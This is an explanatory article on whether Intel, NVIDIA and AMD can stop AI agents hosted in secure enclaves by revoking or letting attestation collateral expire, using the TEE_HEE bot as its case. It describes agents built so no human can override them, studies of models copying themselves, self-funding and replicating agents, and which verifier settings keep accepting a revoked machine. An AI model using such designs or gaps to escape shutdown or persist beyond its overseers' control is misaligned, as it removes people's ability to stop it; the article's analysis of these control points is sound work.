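# Can chip makers stop AI agents in secure enclaves by revoking attestation?

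## What is an enclave agent, and why does it depend on a chip maker?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps and calls on other software, with little or no human involvement between steps. An enclave agent keeps its program and secret keys inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. This is a region of a processor, or a whole virtual machine, whose memory the hardware shields from everyone outside it, including the machine's owner. No person, including the people who wrote the agent, can then sign a payment or message in its place. Strangers can check that an agent works this way, but only with the help of the company that made the processor, usually Intel, AMD or NVIDIA.

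An early example is TEE_HEE, a bot that appeared on X on 29 October 2024, according to the timeline in *TEE Meme Coin Community*, a post by Phala, the company whose software hosted it. People from the AI company Nous Research built it with people from Teleport and Flashbots, two groups that work on cryptocurrency infrastructure. It posted every half hour and did little else. It was unusual because its makers claimed that they could not post for it and that nobody had to take their word for this.

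### Protecting a program from its own computer

On an ordinary computer, each layer of software can see everything above it. The operating system can read the memory of any program it runs. The hypervisor, which lets one physical machine host several virtual ones, can read the memory of every operating system on top of it. Whoever rents out the machine controls these lower layers, so they can copy a password or a private key out of any program on it.

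A TEE breaks this ordering in hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the two fields meet, describes two main properties of TEEs. The first is isolation, which means that even the operating system and the hypervisor cannot inspect the protected computation or tamper with it. The second is remote attestation, which lets someone on a different machine check signed evidence of which code is running. Most phones already contain a TEE, which protects data such as the face template used to unlock the phone.

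Server processors offer this at two scales. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect one program, or a chosen part of one, and leave the operating system outside. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system, so a developer can move an existing service in without rewriting it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that this means trusting a larger body of code. A virtual machine suits agents better because they tend to need a database, a browser and many libraries. TEE_HEE, for example, used TDX.

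Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), which the CPU's protection does not cover. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, generally available on its H100 chip since June 2024, extends the protected region into the GPU's memory and encrypts the traffic between GPU and CPU. Allen and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. An agent that runs its own model this way depends on both the CPU and the GPU, which often come from different chip makers.

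An enclave's security depends on its trusted computing base (TCB), which consists of hardware, firmware and microcode (the processor's own low-level instructions). A flaw in any of these can undo the protection. Allen and colleagues give the ÆPIC Leak as their best example. An Intel processor failed to clear part of a private register, so an attacker using only software could extract secrets from enclaves and forge their attestations.

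Enclaves also lose whatever they hold when the machine restarts. To preserve data, an enclave usually seals it, which means encrypting it under a key that only the same enclave on the same processor can derive. The encrypted copy can then sit on an ordinary disk.

The hardware does not resist physical attack, although Phala told its readers that even hackers with physical access could not tamper with TEE_HEE. Makers of server processors gave up that resistance to protect very large memories at low cost, adopting a form of encryption in which identical data always produces identical ciphertext. An attack called TEE.Fail exploits this with a device on the memory bus. An agent's security therefore still depends on who has physical access to the server, even when it doesn't depend on who controls the operating system.

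### How TEE_HEE locked out its makers

On Ethereum, a public blockchain, whoever holds an account's private key controls its funds. Securing this key was the easy part, because the program generated it inside the enclave and never sent it out.

The X account was harder, because the developers had set it up and knew its password. They could also have got back in through a password reset, a linked phone number, a connected app or a browser that was still logged in. Nous Research describes how the program closed these routes one by one.

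The program first opened a browser inside the enclave, and the developers supplied the address and password of an email account at Cock.li. They chose Cock.li because it allows accounts with no recovery option. The program checked that this account had none and set a new password it had generated. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, replaced the linked email address with the Cock.li one, deleted any phone number, disconnected every app and ended every open session. Finally, it obtained an OAuth token, a credential that lets software post without the password, and used that from then on. The virtual machine accepted no remote logins, and an administrator could only stop it.

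The lockout was set to end seven days after launch, when the program would print the credentials to a log so that a human could recover the account or pass it on to another AI.

The makers of the X bot went to this trouble because of Truth Terminal, an earlier AI account created by the researcher Andy Ayrey. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) reports that Truth Terminal secured $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, and that a token launched by its supporters reached a peak valuation of $1 billion. A human relayed its posts by hand. With so much money depending on those posts, it was reasonable to want to know whether he relayed them faithfully, but followers had no way to tell. Nous Research called this the "mechanical turk problem".

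### One attestation, from start to finish

People outside an enclave need proof that a password was changed inside it. TEE_HEE offered an attestation, which is a signed proof of which code runs on which hardware. The chip maker certifies the key used to sign it. Attestation happens in this order.

1. The machine measures the code. As the virtual machine starts, TDX computes hashes of what it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a single byte of the original changes. One covers the initial image of the virtual machine, and a set of registers records what loads afterwards, including, for TEE_HEE, the file that names the exact application.

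2. The machine signs a quote. This is Intel's name for the signed statement that contains the measurements, the state of the hardware and firmware, and a field that the program fills in for itself. TEE_HEE wrote the name of its X account there. Its code reached that line only after the password change, so a quote with that name in it was evidence that the takeover had happened.

3. The signature leads back to the vendor. The key that signed the quote has a certificate, another key signed that certificate, and so on up to a root certificate that Intel publishes. Anyone can follow the chain upwards. Nobody can forge one without a key that Intel has certified.

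4. A verifier checks the quote. The verifier, a person or more often a piece of software, tests the signatures and compares the machine's state with collateral, the vendor-signed data about which certificates and versions are currently good. It also compares the measurements with those that the published code ought to produce.

5. A relying party decides. This is whoever acts on the result: a follower who believes the bot, a service that hands it a password, a smart contract (a program on a blockchain) that lets it move money. The relying party may be the verifier itself or may trust somebody else's check. It may also never ask.

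In TEE_HEE's case, Phala showed that running three published hashes through the register's algorithm in order gives the measurement in the quote. One was the hash of the configuration file that names the application. The developers could not publish this file because it contained API keys, so they published a zero-knowledge proof. This cryptographic method shows that the file has the right hash and names the right application without revealing anything else. Outsiders could inspect the virtual machine's base image, but Phala admitted that they could not yet rebuild it bit for bit from source.

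Even a perfect attestation result shows only that a particular environment started in a particular state with particular software. Somebody still has to read the code to judge whether it deserves trust. Ritual, a company that builds infrastructure for autonomous agents, acknowledges this limit in its manifesto, *TEEs as the Execution Layer of Autonomous Intelligence*. TEE_HEE's language model ran outside the enclave. The program sent its queries to OpenRouter, a commercial gateway to many models, and Nous Research said openly that it was trusting OpenRouter to run them faithfully.

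A verifier who wants current evidence can send a random number and require the quote to include it. TEE_HEE's quote came from a single moment just after the takeover, so followers had to use it and the published code to infer what happened over the following days. After seven days, they could no longer make that inference, because a human could have the password by then.

### Running, and being believed

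To run, TEE_HEE needed a computer with the right kind of processor, electricity, a network connection and a model to query, and each came from someone who could withhold it. Its makers noted that they could shut down the one machine it ran on. OpenRouter could have refused its queries. X could have suspended its account, leaving the program running with nowhere to post. Intel had sold the processor and had no part in the half-hourly posts.

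To convince followers that nobody else was writing its posts, TEE_HEE needed the quote, the chain of certificates up to Intel and a public copy of its code. X required only a password and a token, as it would from anybody. Without that proof, TEE_HEE would keep posting, but its followers would no longer have a reason to believe that it was the only one writing the posts.

For an agent built like this one, the chip maker's signature matters for little more than reputation. Other designs require an agent to pass attestation in order to operate. In the system Ritual describes, a key management service (KMS) releases secrets only to approved software that has passed attestation, and an agent can move to a new machine only if its identity, keys and memory can follow it into a freshly attested enclave. An agent of that kind that cannot pass attestation will eventually lose access to its keys. A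 chip maker's power over an agent therefore depends a good deal on which of these two designs the agent uses.

### Why people fear, or want, an agent nobody can stop

Most people who use enclaves want to keep a cloud operator from reading customer data or altering what an agent receives from its tools, not to make an agent unstoppable. In a 2025 industry survey of more than 600 IT leaders, cited by Forough and colleagues, 18% said their organisations already used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting or testing it. But the same hardware protections also block an operator who has good reason to intervene.

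Allen and colleagues call the worst case "Unstoppable Autonomous Agents", meaning autonomous agents that cannot be shut down and may have their own wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Somebody might release one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its sandbox and copy itself. They fear such agents even if nobody intends harm, because training rewards capture human intentions imperfectly and agents with very different goals tend to find money and continued operation useful. They cite studies in which models copied themselves on a single machine but did not manage to spread to outside servers, partly because they struggled with identity checks. They expect such abilities to keep improving fast.

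An enclave alone is not enough to produce such an agent, because it protects secrets and code but cannot keep the machine switched on, as the makers of TEE_HEE acknowledged. To persist, an agent also needs other hosts to move to and money to pay them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states these conditions as two inequalities. An agent funds itself when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is the cost of running it over the same period. Its lineage persists when new copies start faster than others can take them down. TEE_HEE was far from meeting either condition, since it ran on one machine and had almost no income. Qu and colleagues thought earning was the weak point for agents in general, and cited a test in which agents completed about 2.5% of freelance jobs. That figure dates from 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since.

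Spore.fun comes closer. On this platform, agents hold their keys in enclaves on Phala's network of rented machines, issue their own tokens to pay for computing, and create offspring when their market value passes a threshold. Hu and Rong call it a nearly maximal case of a sovereign agent. They define sovereignty narrowly as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". Sovereignty in this sense has nothing to do with rights or legitimacy, and it comes in degrees, since an agent may fully control its funds but still lose its X account.

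Hu and Rong worry that law works by addressing somebody. *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) distinguishes an accountability gap, where nobody can find the responsible person, from an incapacitation gap, where the responsible person is known but can do nothing. Its example of the second is Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that obscures where funds come from. A court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison, but the software kept running. Hu and Rong think an agent would have no kill switch if it ran in an enclave, on machines that anyone may offer for rent, with its own money and unchangeable contracts.

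Others want this. Ritual holds that an agent is not emancipated if a human can seize its keys, and that a system does not count as an agent until it can keep its own keys, memory and money. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design project, invites people to draft instructions for an agent that would act for them after death, beyond the reach of any relative, court or platform. One participant wanted the agent to keep retouching their photographs forever. Its grimmer companion piece, *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), imagines a man whose trading agent keeps trading after he dies, and whose heirs have a will and a court order but no address at which to serve them.

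Other people would release such agents for the sake of it. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, an essay on AI policy, describes encounters with some, a few of them well funded, who intend to release whole swarms as performance art or to prove that computation can never be unsafe. The essay treats self-sovereign agents as inevitable and opposes a total ban, arguing that this would push the harmless ones into crime. That is a forecast with little evidence behind it. But if even a few people intend to release such agents, it is worth knowing who could stop the agents.

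### The party that remains

Designers of sovereign agents remove dependencies where they can. They use many hosts in case one shuts the agent down, a blockchain in case a bank freezes its account, and a model with publicly downloadable weights in case a company cuts off access. These measures don't remove the dependence on the chip maker. An agent can keep moving between rented machines, but each one will contain a processor from one of the same few companies, and strangers rely on that company's certificate to verify that the enclave is genuine. Ritual concedes that TEEs are vendor-specific and depend on roots of trust in the hardware.

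The literature on sovereign agents mostly overlooks this. Hu and Rong write in *Sovereign Agents* that the manufacturer cannot remotely access enclaves it engineered to be inaccessible. Hu and Fangting list TEE manufacturers among the parties who can neither see inside an enclave nor stop the agent. They may well be right that manufacturers cannot see inside, but outsiders cannot verify it. Allen and colleagues warn that nobody can rule out a back door in the hardware, and that nothing in the design prevents a manufacturer working with a spy agency from issuing valid attestations for a fake enclave. The manufacturer could then pass the fake off as real, though this would not necessarily let it read an enclave that is already running.

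A chip maker that cannot open an enclave may still be able to stop the agent inside, because it signs the certificates that others use to recognise the enclave and can revoke them. Hu and Rong define an agent as sovereign only if no single party can override its continued existence, and the chip maker is a single party. Whether it can end the agent may well depend on what the agent needs attestation for. TEE_HEE needed Intel's signature only to be believed, while other agents must present a valid quote before they get their keys. In both cases, the answer depends on what the company can withdraw and who would check.

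## What can Intel revoke, mark out of date or stop?

Intel is not involved when a machine signs a quote, and usually not when somebody checks one. The verifier uses collateral that Intel signed earlier and that anyone can download. Intel can therefore act against an enclave agent only by changing that collateral or ceasing to sign it. It can revoke one machine's certificate, revoke the authority that certified a whole class of machines, declare a type of processor out of date, reject its own signing software, or let the collateral expire. Some of these measures can take effect the same day for a verifier that checks for updates, but the one Intel uses routinely takes a year to reach a verifier that keeps the default settings.

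### The certificates behind a quote

Intel's root certificate belongs to the Intel SGX Root CA. A certificate authority (CA) is a key whose owner uses it to certify other keys. No higher key exists to certify the root, so Intel signed the root certificate with the root key itself. The certificate expires at the end of 2049. Beekman (2025), who works for the confidential-computing software company Fortanix, points out in *Act now* that TDX depends on the same root, despite the root's name.

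In its specification for these certificates, Intel (2020) puts three more certificates directly below the root. The Platform CA certifies machines with several processor packages, which in practice means multi-socket servers. The Processor CA certifies machines with a single package. Both are intermediate certificates and last about 15 years. The third, the TCB Signing certificate, lasts about seven years and certifies no machines. Intel uses that certificate's key to sign the lists of which hardware and firmware versions are current.

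The two intermediate CAs issue certificates for individual machines. Each certificate covers a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), which belongs to one machine in one state of its TCB. When the owner installs a security update, the machine derives a new PCK and needs a new certificate for it. A PCK certificate lasts about seven years and contains an identifier for the machine, a code for the processor type, and the version numbers of the components that matter for security.

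Two small enclaves written by Intel link the PCK to a quote. The quoting enclave creates an attestation key and signs quotes with it. The provisioning certification enclave (PCE) holds the PCK and uses it to sign a statement that the attestation key comes from genuine hardware. TDX works the same way, and Intel notes that the TDX quoting enclave is an SGX enclave, so a TDX server must have SGX switched on. The complete chain runs from the root to the Platform or Processor CA, then to the PCK, the attestation key and the quote.

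To check a quote, a verifier needs the certificates in this chain, the current revocation lists, the list of versions for that type of processor, and a description of the genuine quoting enclave. Intel distributes these through its Provisioning Certification Service, and cloud companies cache copies. In an older system, verifiers sent every quote to an Intel service to be checked, but Intel has since closed that service.

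### Revoking one machine's certificate

A certificate revocation list (CRL) is a signed list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. The Platform CA and the Processor CA each sign one for the PCK certificates they have issued. To revoke a machine's certificate, Intel adds it to the issuing CA's list, then signs and publishes the new list. The signatures on the machine's quotes are still valid, but a verifier with the new list should reject every quote that depends on the revoked certificate.

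Revoking a single PCK certificate is the narrowest of Intel's powers, and it may not shut a machine out completely. Each PCK belongs to one machine in one TCB state, so the same machine can have several certificates. Intel's API documentation includes a request that returns them for all the TCB levels configured for a machine. To shut the machine out, Intel would presumably have to revoke all of them and issue no more. Intel can refuse a multi-socket server at registration, where its service rejects the request if any of the processors is invalid or revoked.

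Intel might be able to make a machine out of date without revoking its certificate, by refusing to issue a new one for the next security update. The machine could keep presenting its old certificate, but the old version numbers in it would eventually put the machine out of date, even if its owner installed the update promptly. Only whoever requested the new certificate would see the refusal, whereas revocation lists are public. This is an inference from how the parts fit together, since Intel describes refusal only as an error that its service can return.

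Intel can publish a new revocation list on any day, but it can't push the list to verifiers. Each list carries a date for the next update, and a verifier may rely on its copy until then. Attacks like TEE.Fail can extract a machine's PCK. On Intel's forum, a user named Elod asked in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* when verifiers would start to reject material signed with a key stolen this way, and whether repair needed a full TCB recovery. Nobody had replied by November 2025, the month of a revocation described in a later section.

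Elod had a good reason to ask, because an attacker could extract the key from a processor while it was offline, sell the processor second-hand, and use the key years later to make a fake enclave look genuine. Revocation exists for this kind of case, but it affects an honest agent running on the same machine as much as the thief, because both depend on the same certificate.

### Revoking an intermediate certificate

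The root signs its own revocation list, which covers the certificates directly below it. If Intel put the Platform CA on that list, a verifier with the new list would no longer find a valid chain to the root from any PCK certificate that the Platform CA had issued. The machines would still hold their keys and could still sign quotes, but the verifier could not validate the certificate chains behind those quotes.

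Intel's API classifies the Xeon Scalable family, which includes most servers that support TDX, as multi-socket platforms. Revoking the Platform CA, which covers those platforms, would therefore probably cut off almost every agent in a TDX virtual machine, along with everyone else using the same hardware. The Processor CA covers single-socket machines, so revoking it would affect agents less. Revoking the TCB Signing certificate would undermine the version lists for both groups, although Intel could replace that certificate without touching any machine.

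This measure could work as quickly as revoking one PCK, since it needs only one new list. Recovery would be much slower, because Intel would have to create a new intermediate CA and issue new certificates for the whole fleet, and every cache would have to fetch them. Intel seems unlikely to do this unless somebody has stolen the intermediate key. No list can usefully revoke the root, because the root signs the only list on which it could appear. To stop trusting the root, a verifier would have to remove it from its own software.

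### Marking a type of processor out of date

Security flaws are much more common than stolen keys, and Intel deals with them through TCB recovery. It issues an update, then publishes new collateral under which machines without the update no longer count as up to date. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* lists five TCB recoveries, numbered 17 to 21, from 2024 to February 2026.

The process relies on security version numbers (SVNs). *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a forum announcement by the Intel moderator Scott_R_Intel, describes an SVN as a value for the "security worthiness" of a component. An SVN is separate from the ordinary version number, and Intel may raise it when an update fixes a security problem. A processor refuses to load microcode with a lower SVN than its current microcode, so an attacker cannot bring back an old flaw by reinstalling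 the old version.

Intel keeps a separate list of acceptable SVNs, known as TCB Info, for each type of processor. A six-byte code called the FMSPC identifies the type. Intel's *Platform TCB* expands the abbreviation as family, model, stepping (a revision of the chip's design), platform type and customised SKU (a variant made for a particular customer). All machines with the same code share one list, so Intel cannot change it for just one of them.

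TCB Info is a table whose rows are called TCB levels, with the most secure first. For a TDX machine, the verifier uses it as follows.

1. It reads the FMSPC from the machine's PCK certificate and finds the TCB Info with the same code.

2. It takes the 16 component SVNs in the certificate and compares them with the 16 in the top row. Each of the machine's numbers must be equal to or higher than the number in the row.

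3. It makes the same comparison for the SVN of the PCE, the enclave that holds the PCK.

4. It compares a further set of SVNs, which come from the quote itself and describe the TDX software and microcode.

5. If every comparison succeeds, the machine gets the status written in that row. If any fails, the verifier moves down one row and starts again. If no row matches, the machine's level is unsupported.

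6. For newer versions of the TDX module, the Intel software that manages protected virtual machines, the verifier looks up the module's own SVN in a separate list.

Let *s<sub>j</sub>* be the machine's number for component *j*, and *r<sub>ij</sub>* the minimum for that component in row *i*. Row *i* matches when *s<sub>j</sub>* ≥ *r<sub>ij</sub>* for every *j*, and the machine gets the status of the first matching row.

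### One quote, matched by hand

Take an invented processor type with only four numbers to compare: the microcode that loads with the BIOS, the microcode that the operating system loads later, the PCE, and the TDX microcode. A server has the numbers 8, 8, 13 and 8. These are the highest available, so on Monday it matches the top row and the verifier reads "UpToDate". On Tuesday Intel announces a flaw, releases a fix and publishes this table:

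| Row | BIOS microcode | Later microcode | PCE | TDX microcode | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 13 | 9 | UpToDate |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 13 | 8 | OutOfDate |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 | Revoked |

The verifier starts at row 1, which the server fails because 8 is less than 9. All four numbers are high enough for row 2, so the server is now "OutOfDate". The server itself hasn't changed, but Intel has added a row above the one it used to match and changed the old row's status.

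Suppose the owner installs the new microcode through the operating system but doesn't update the BIOS. After the server gets a new certificate, its numbers are 8, 9, 13 and 9. Three of them satisfy row 1, but the BIOS microcode is still at 8, so the server matches row 2 again. Another server that nobody has maintained for years, with 6, 6, 12 and 6, matches row 3 and gets the status "Revoked". A server with 4 in the first column matches no row.

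Finally, the owner updates the BIOS too. The server obtains a PCK certificate with the numbers 9, 9, 13 and 9, which matches row 1. The platform is now up to date, but its TDX module may not be. If the quote shows module version 1 with an SVN of 4, and Intel's list requires 5 for that version, the module is outdated.

### The statuses between good and bad

Intel defines seven statuses for a platform. "UpToDate" means that the machine has all the updates that attestation currently enforces. "OutOfDate" means that at least one is missing. "Revoked" means that Intel no longer trusts a platform at that level. This last status applies to a row of the table and is unrelated to revocation lists. A machine can lose the status by installing updates that move it to a higher row, if such updates are available.

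The other statuses describe machines whose security depends on something besides updates. "ConfigurationNeeded" means a setting on the machine may leave a known weakness open. Intel's examples include integrated graphics, unlocked voltage controls and hyper-threading, which lets two streams of instructions share one processor core. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the program inside the enclave may itself need changes. Intel's collateral cannot show whether the program has them, so even a carefully written agent keeps this status. "ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded" combines the two, and "OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded" means the machine is out of date and may also have a bad setting.

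These distinctions can affect whether an agent keeps running, because Intel assigns the label but leaves the relying party to decide whether to accept the machine. Intel gives the example of a relying party that accepts an outdated machine because the missing fixes are for very minor flaws.

### Who gets hit, and how they recover

A TCB recovery affects every machine of the listed types that lacks the fix. For TDX, recovery 19 covered only one product, a version of the Xeon 6 code-named Sierra Forest. Recovery 20 was broader and included the fourth-generation Xeon Scalable processors (Sapphire Rapids). The older Ice Lake servers needed no fix from recovery 20 or 21. When nothing has changed for a platform, Intel recertifies its existing level with a newer date.

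A machine's owner can normally fix this by updating, though the work varies. On a Sapphire Rapids server, recovery 20 required a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer and a new TDX module, but recovery 21 required only the module. The host can replace the module while virtual machines keep running if its hypervisor supports this. Otherwise, it has to restart. Some SGX fixes require the owner to shut down every enclave on the machine before the new SVN takes effect. An agent cannot do any of this from inside its enclave, so it needs its host to update, or it has to find another host that already has.

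Intel sets an end date for servicing each product, after which it stops looking for flaws or issuing fixes. At the first TCB recovery after that date, Intel attaches a notice to the product's TCB Info, and the machine can no longer get any positive result, even if it is updated. This is the closest the recovery process comes to a permanent stop. It applies to an entire product line, and Intel announces the dates on its support pages, so an agent's host would normally know in advance.

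In 2025, a mistake in the table alone meant that, for almost three months, servers with every necessary update could still fall short of the best result. From mid-May, collateral for recovery 19 required some Ice Lake servers to have new microcode in their BIOS, although microcode loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Intel called this "over-enforcing" and scheduled a correction for 8 August. The mistake affected only verifiers that had requested the newest collateral, which most didn't need to do.

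### "Early" and "standard"

When a verifier requests collateral, it can add a parameter called "update". With the value "early", it gets the new version on the day Intel discloses the flaw. With "standard", or with no parameter at all, it gets the same version 12 months later. Intel's dates for the three most recent recoveries on its list are exact:

| TCB recovery | Served to "early" requests | Served by default |
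|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

A TDX server that has every fix up to recovery 20 but none from recovery 21 has therefore been out of date for "early" verifiers since 10 February 2026, but remains up to date for everybody else until 10 February 2027. An agent on that server might lose access to one service a year before another.

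The gap used to be much smaller. In the older system, an Intel service checked every quote and could apply only one grace period to everyone, though some software vendors wanted a long one, some a short one and some none. When Intel let verifiers do their own checking, it made the default collateral available about six to eight weeks after disclosure, with the "early" option for those that wanted it sooner. Beekman puts the earlier gap at six weeks or less. He reports that for the recovery of 12 March 2024, Intel kept the outdated version valid for up to six months, and that it extended this to 12 months for the recovery of 12 November 2024.

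Intel's reason is that a sudden change could deny service to a large share of the people who use a relying party's product, through no fault of their own. A cloud company needs time to update its whole fleet, and it often has to wait for BIOS updates from server makers. Scott_R_Intel presents the longer gap as a way to give customers more choice. Beekman objects that a year is much longer than the usual time for installing security patches. He has a commercial interest in stricter checking, but his complaint is fair because attackers can also read the disclosure on the first day.

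The year's delay is Intel's policy, and the format of the collateral doesn't require it. In its documentation, Intel describes the delay as "commonly 12 months" and promises only to try to email subscribers about planned deviations. Intel has moved dates before, and in 2022 it reconsidered a plan to start enforcing that year's fixes on 19 July. If it wanted a recovery to take effect quickly, it could presumably give "early" and "standard" requests the same collateral on the same day. Verifiers would then detect the change as soon as they refreshed their copies.

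### Two valid lists, and how to tell them apart

The long gap created a problem for people who wanted to insist on the newer TCB Info. Throughout the year, Intel signs both the older and the newer versions with the same key and gives both fresh dates, so neither has expired and both lead back to the same root. A verifier often receives its collateral from the company that runs the server, and that company may prefer the older version because it gives its machines a better status. Beekman argued that a cloud provider could put off security updates for 12 months without the customer finding out.

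Each version of TCB Info carries a TCB evaluation data number, which goes up by one with every recovery. But a verifier that received a list numbered 17 couldn't tell from the Intel-signed data supplied by the host whether 18 existed, though it could ask Intel directly for the "early" version. Fortanix raised this problem with Intel in September 2024.

In April 2025 Intel began publishing a signed list of TCB evaluation data numbers, each with the date of its recovery. A verifier can now set its own rule, such as accepting no TCB Info more than 60 days behind the newest recovery. It uses the list to find the lowest number the rule allows and rejects any TCB Info with a lower one. The host can still supply old TCB Info, but the verifier can detect this from the number it contains.

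Verifiers can also request a specific version by number. Intel's service supplies any version from the one that a "standard" request returns up to the one that an "early" request returns. It returns the error "410 Gone" for older versions and "404 Not Found" for newer ones. By Intel's published dates, the standard version for TDX on 1 June 2026 was 19 and the early version was 21. A verifier could therefore have requested 20 by number, but 18 was no longer available.

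This matters for cloud companies that update in stages, because their machines may meet recovery 20 but not yet 21. It also affects how fast Intel can act against an agent, because a verifier that enforces a minimum number gets the entry for a new recovery only when it next refreshes its list of numbers. Intel warns that it may add an entry at any time, so a copy of the list may lack the latest recovery even before its renewal date.

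### Rejecting the quoting enclave

Intel can also change the status of the quoting enclave, the software that signs the processors' quotes, without changing the status of the processors themselves. It publishes a signed description of the genuine quoting enclave, called the enclave identity. The verifier checks that the signer, product and configuration in this description match those in a report about the enclave that produced the quote. It then compares that enclave's security version number (SVN) with a list of levels in the enclave identity, each marked "UpToDate", "OutOfDate" or "Revoked".

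If Intel raised the required SVN, a quote from an older quoting enclave would get a bad status even if the processor had every update. The SGX and TDX quoting enclaves have separate identities, but neither identity contains an FMSPC, so each applies to every type of processor. One change to the TDX identity could therefore affect all TDX servers that had not installed the newer enclave, including those whose hardware had no flaw.

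The owner can fix this fairly easily by installing a new quoting enclave and reloading it, which Intel says does not require restarting the machine. But the new enclave has to come from Intel, because the verifier checks for Intel's signature on it. If Intel marked the current version out of date and supplied no replacement, owners could not restore a good status under Intel's collateral. This would also cut off the customers who pay for attestation.

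The same "early" and "standard" options apply to the enclave identity, so by default this change also takes about a year to arrive. Intel treats the enclave identity and the TCB Info published with it as parts of one recovery, giving them the same evaluation number and updating their numbers together.

### Letting the collateral expire

All the measures so far require Intel to sign something, but Intel could also stop signing. Each TCB Info has an issue date and a date by which Intel expects to issue the next one. In the example in Intel's API documentation, the dates are 13 April and 13 May 2022, 30 days apart. The enclave identities in the documentation have the same interval, and Intel describes 30 days as the common period for its collateral generally.

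If Intel signed its last TCB Info today, that copy would expire in 30 days, and a copy signed three weeks ago would expire in nine. After that, quotes from affected machines would still have valid signatures, but verifiers would have no current TCB Info to judge them against. Intel could do this to one type of processor by letting only the TCB Info for its FMSPC expire. If Intel stopped signing altogether, every SGX and TDX machine would be affected within about a month. A long failure of Intel's signing systems would have the same effect.

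Expiry is thus slower than a revocation list that a verifier fetches immediately, but usually much faster than a recovery under the default settings. It also limits how long a cloud company can delay a recovery by keeping an old signed copy of the collateral in its cache. But the company can still fetch a newly signed "standard" version each month, which is why Intel also needed evaluation numbers.

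Intel can extend the expiry date to give owners more time, and verifiers can extend it for themselves. Intel's software library for checking quotes reports expired collateral as a separate value, which Intel says a program may ignore to allow a longer grace period. Such a program could keep accepting an agent's quotes after Intel had stopped signing. It would also rely on old revocation lists and version tables, so it would miss any revocation Intel had published since.

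## What can NVIDIA revoke or stop, and how does AMD compare?

NVIDIA has power only over agents that run their own model on a GPU in confidential mode. TEE_HEE sent its model queries to OpenRouter, so NVIDIA had nothing to revoke. If an agent does keep its model inside the enclave, NVIDIA can revoke the certificate of a single GPU, revoke or suspend a driver or firmware version, or stop serving verifiers. Verifiers normally query NVIDIA over the internet during the check, so its decisions can take effect within about a day, whereas Intel signs its collateral weeks ahead.

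### How a GPU attests

NVIDIA publishes little about how this works inside the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) reconstructs much of it from intercepted exchanges between NVIDIA's software and an H100.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a device identity key into each GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. When the GPU starts, it derives a second key, the attestation key, from the identity key and measurements of its firmware, and certifies the second key with the first. The verifier is usually software inside the agent's own confidential virtual machine.

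1. It collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the certificates for the attestation key and the device identity key. The driver supplies the three above them, known as the provisioner, model and root certificates. The verifier replaces the root with its own copy, in case somebody has tampered with the driver.

2. It checks the signatures and queries NVIDIA about whether each certificate is still good. It does this through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), a standard way to put that question to a certificate's issuer.

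3. It requests a report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, along with the versions of the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware that starts the GPU).

4. It downloads a reference integrity manifest (RIM) for each of those two versions. A RIM is NVIDIA's signed list of the measurements that a correct driver or VBIOS should show. Each RIM has its own certificate chain, which the verifier also checks through OCSP.

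5. It compares the report with the two manifests. A single mismatch is enough to fail the GPU.

### The three services

A verifier that follows these steps depends on two NVIDIA services, one for OCSP and one for manifests. A third service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), runs the whole check on NVIDIA's side and returns a signed token, which a relying party can accept without examining the GPU's report.

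The OCSP service reports a certificate's status as "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and attestation ordinarily succeeds only if the status is "good". NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* lists separate NRAS error codes for a revoked certificate, an unknown one and a failure to reach the OCSP service, but NRAS returns an empty result in all three cases. An OCSP outage can therefore stop an agent from getting a token, just as revoking its GPU's certificate would.

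If the manifest service doesn't respond, the verifier has a signed report but nothing to compare it with. NVIDIA could presumably cause the same problem by withdrawing one manifest, without revoking anything. A verifier that had saved a copy could still check the report. *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a wiki page from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, notes that NVIDIA's manifest responses include no caching instructions, so each client decides how long to keep them.

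NRAS is the easiest of the three to do without, since anyone can run the check locally, but some other services depend on it. Intel sells an attestation service, Trust Authority, that checks a TDX virtual machine and its GPUs together. It verifies the processor's quote itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NRAS. If NRAS is unavailable, Trust Authority returns an error instead of a token (Intel, 2026). An outage at NVIDIA could therefore make an agent fail the combined check even if nothing is wrong with its Intel processor.

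### Revoking one GPU

NVIDIA can reject a single GPU by revoking its device identity certificate, and the owner cannot repair this with an update. NVIDIA's troubleshooting guide recommends that users whose GPU certificate chain contains a revoked certificate stop using the device or software and get a replacement. Revocation is simpler for a GPU than for an Intel machine, because the GPU keeps the same identity key for life, while an Intel machine can have a different PCK certificate for each TCB state.

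Many servers hold eight GPUs, and large models often need several at once. Trust Authority accepts up to eight GPUs in one request and gives a single overall result for the group. One revoked GPU would presumably fail all eight, unless the relying party checks the separate GPU results that come with the token.

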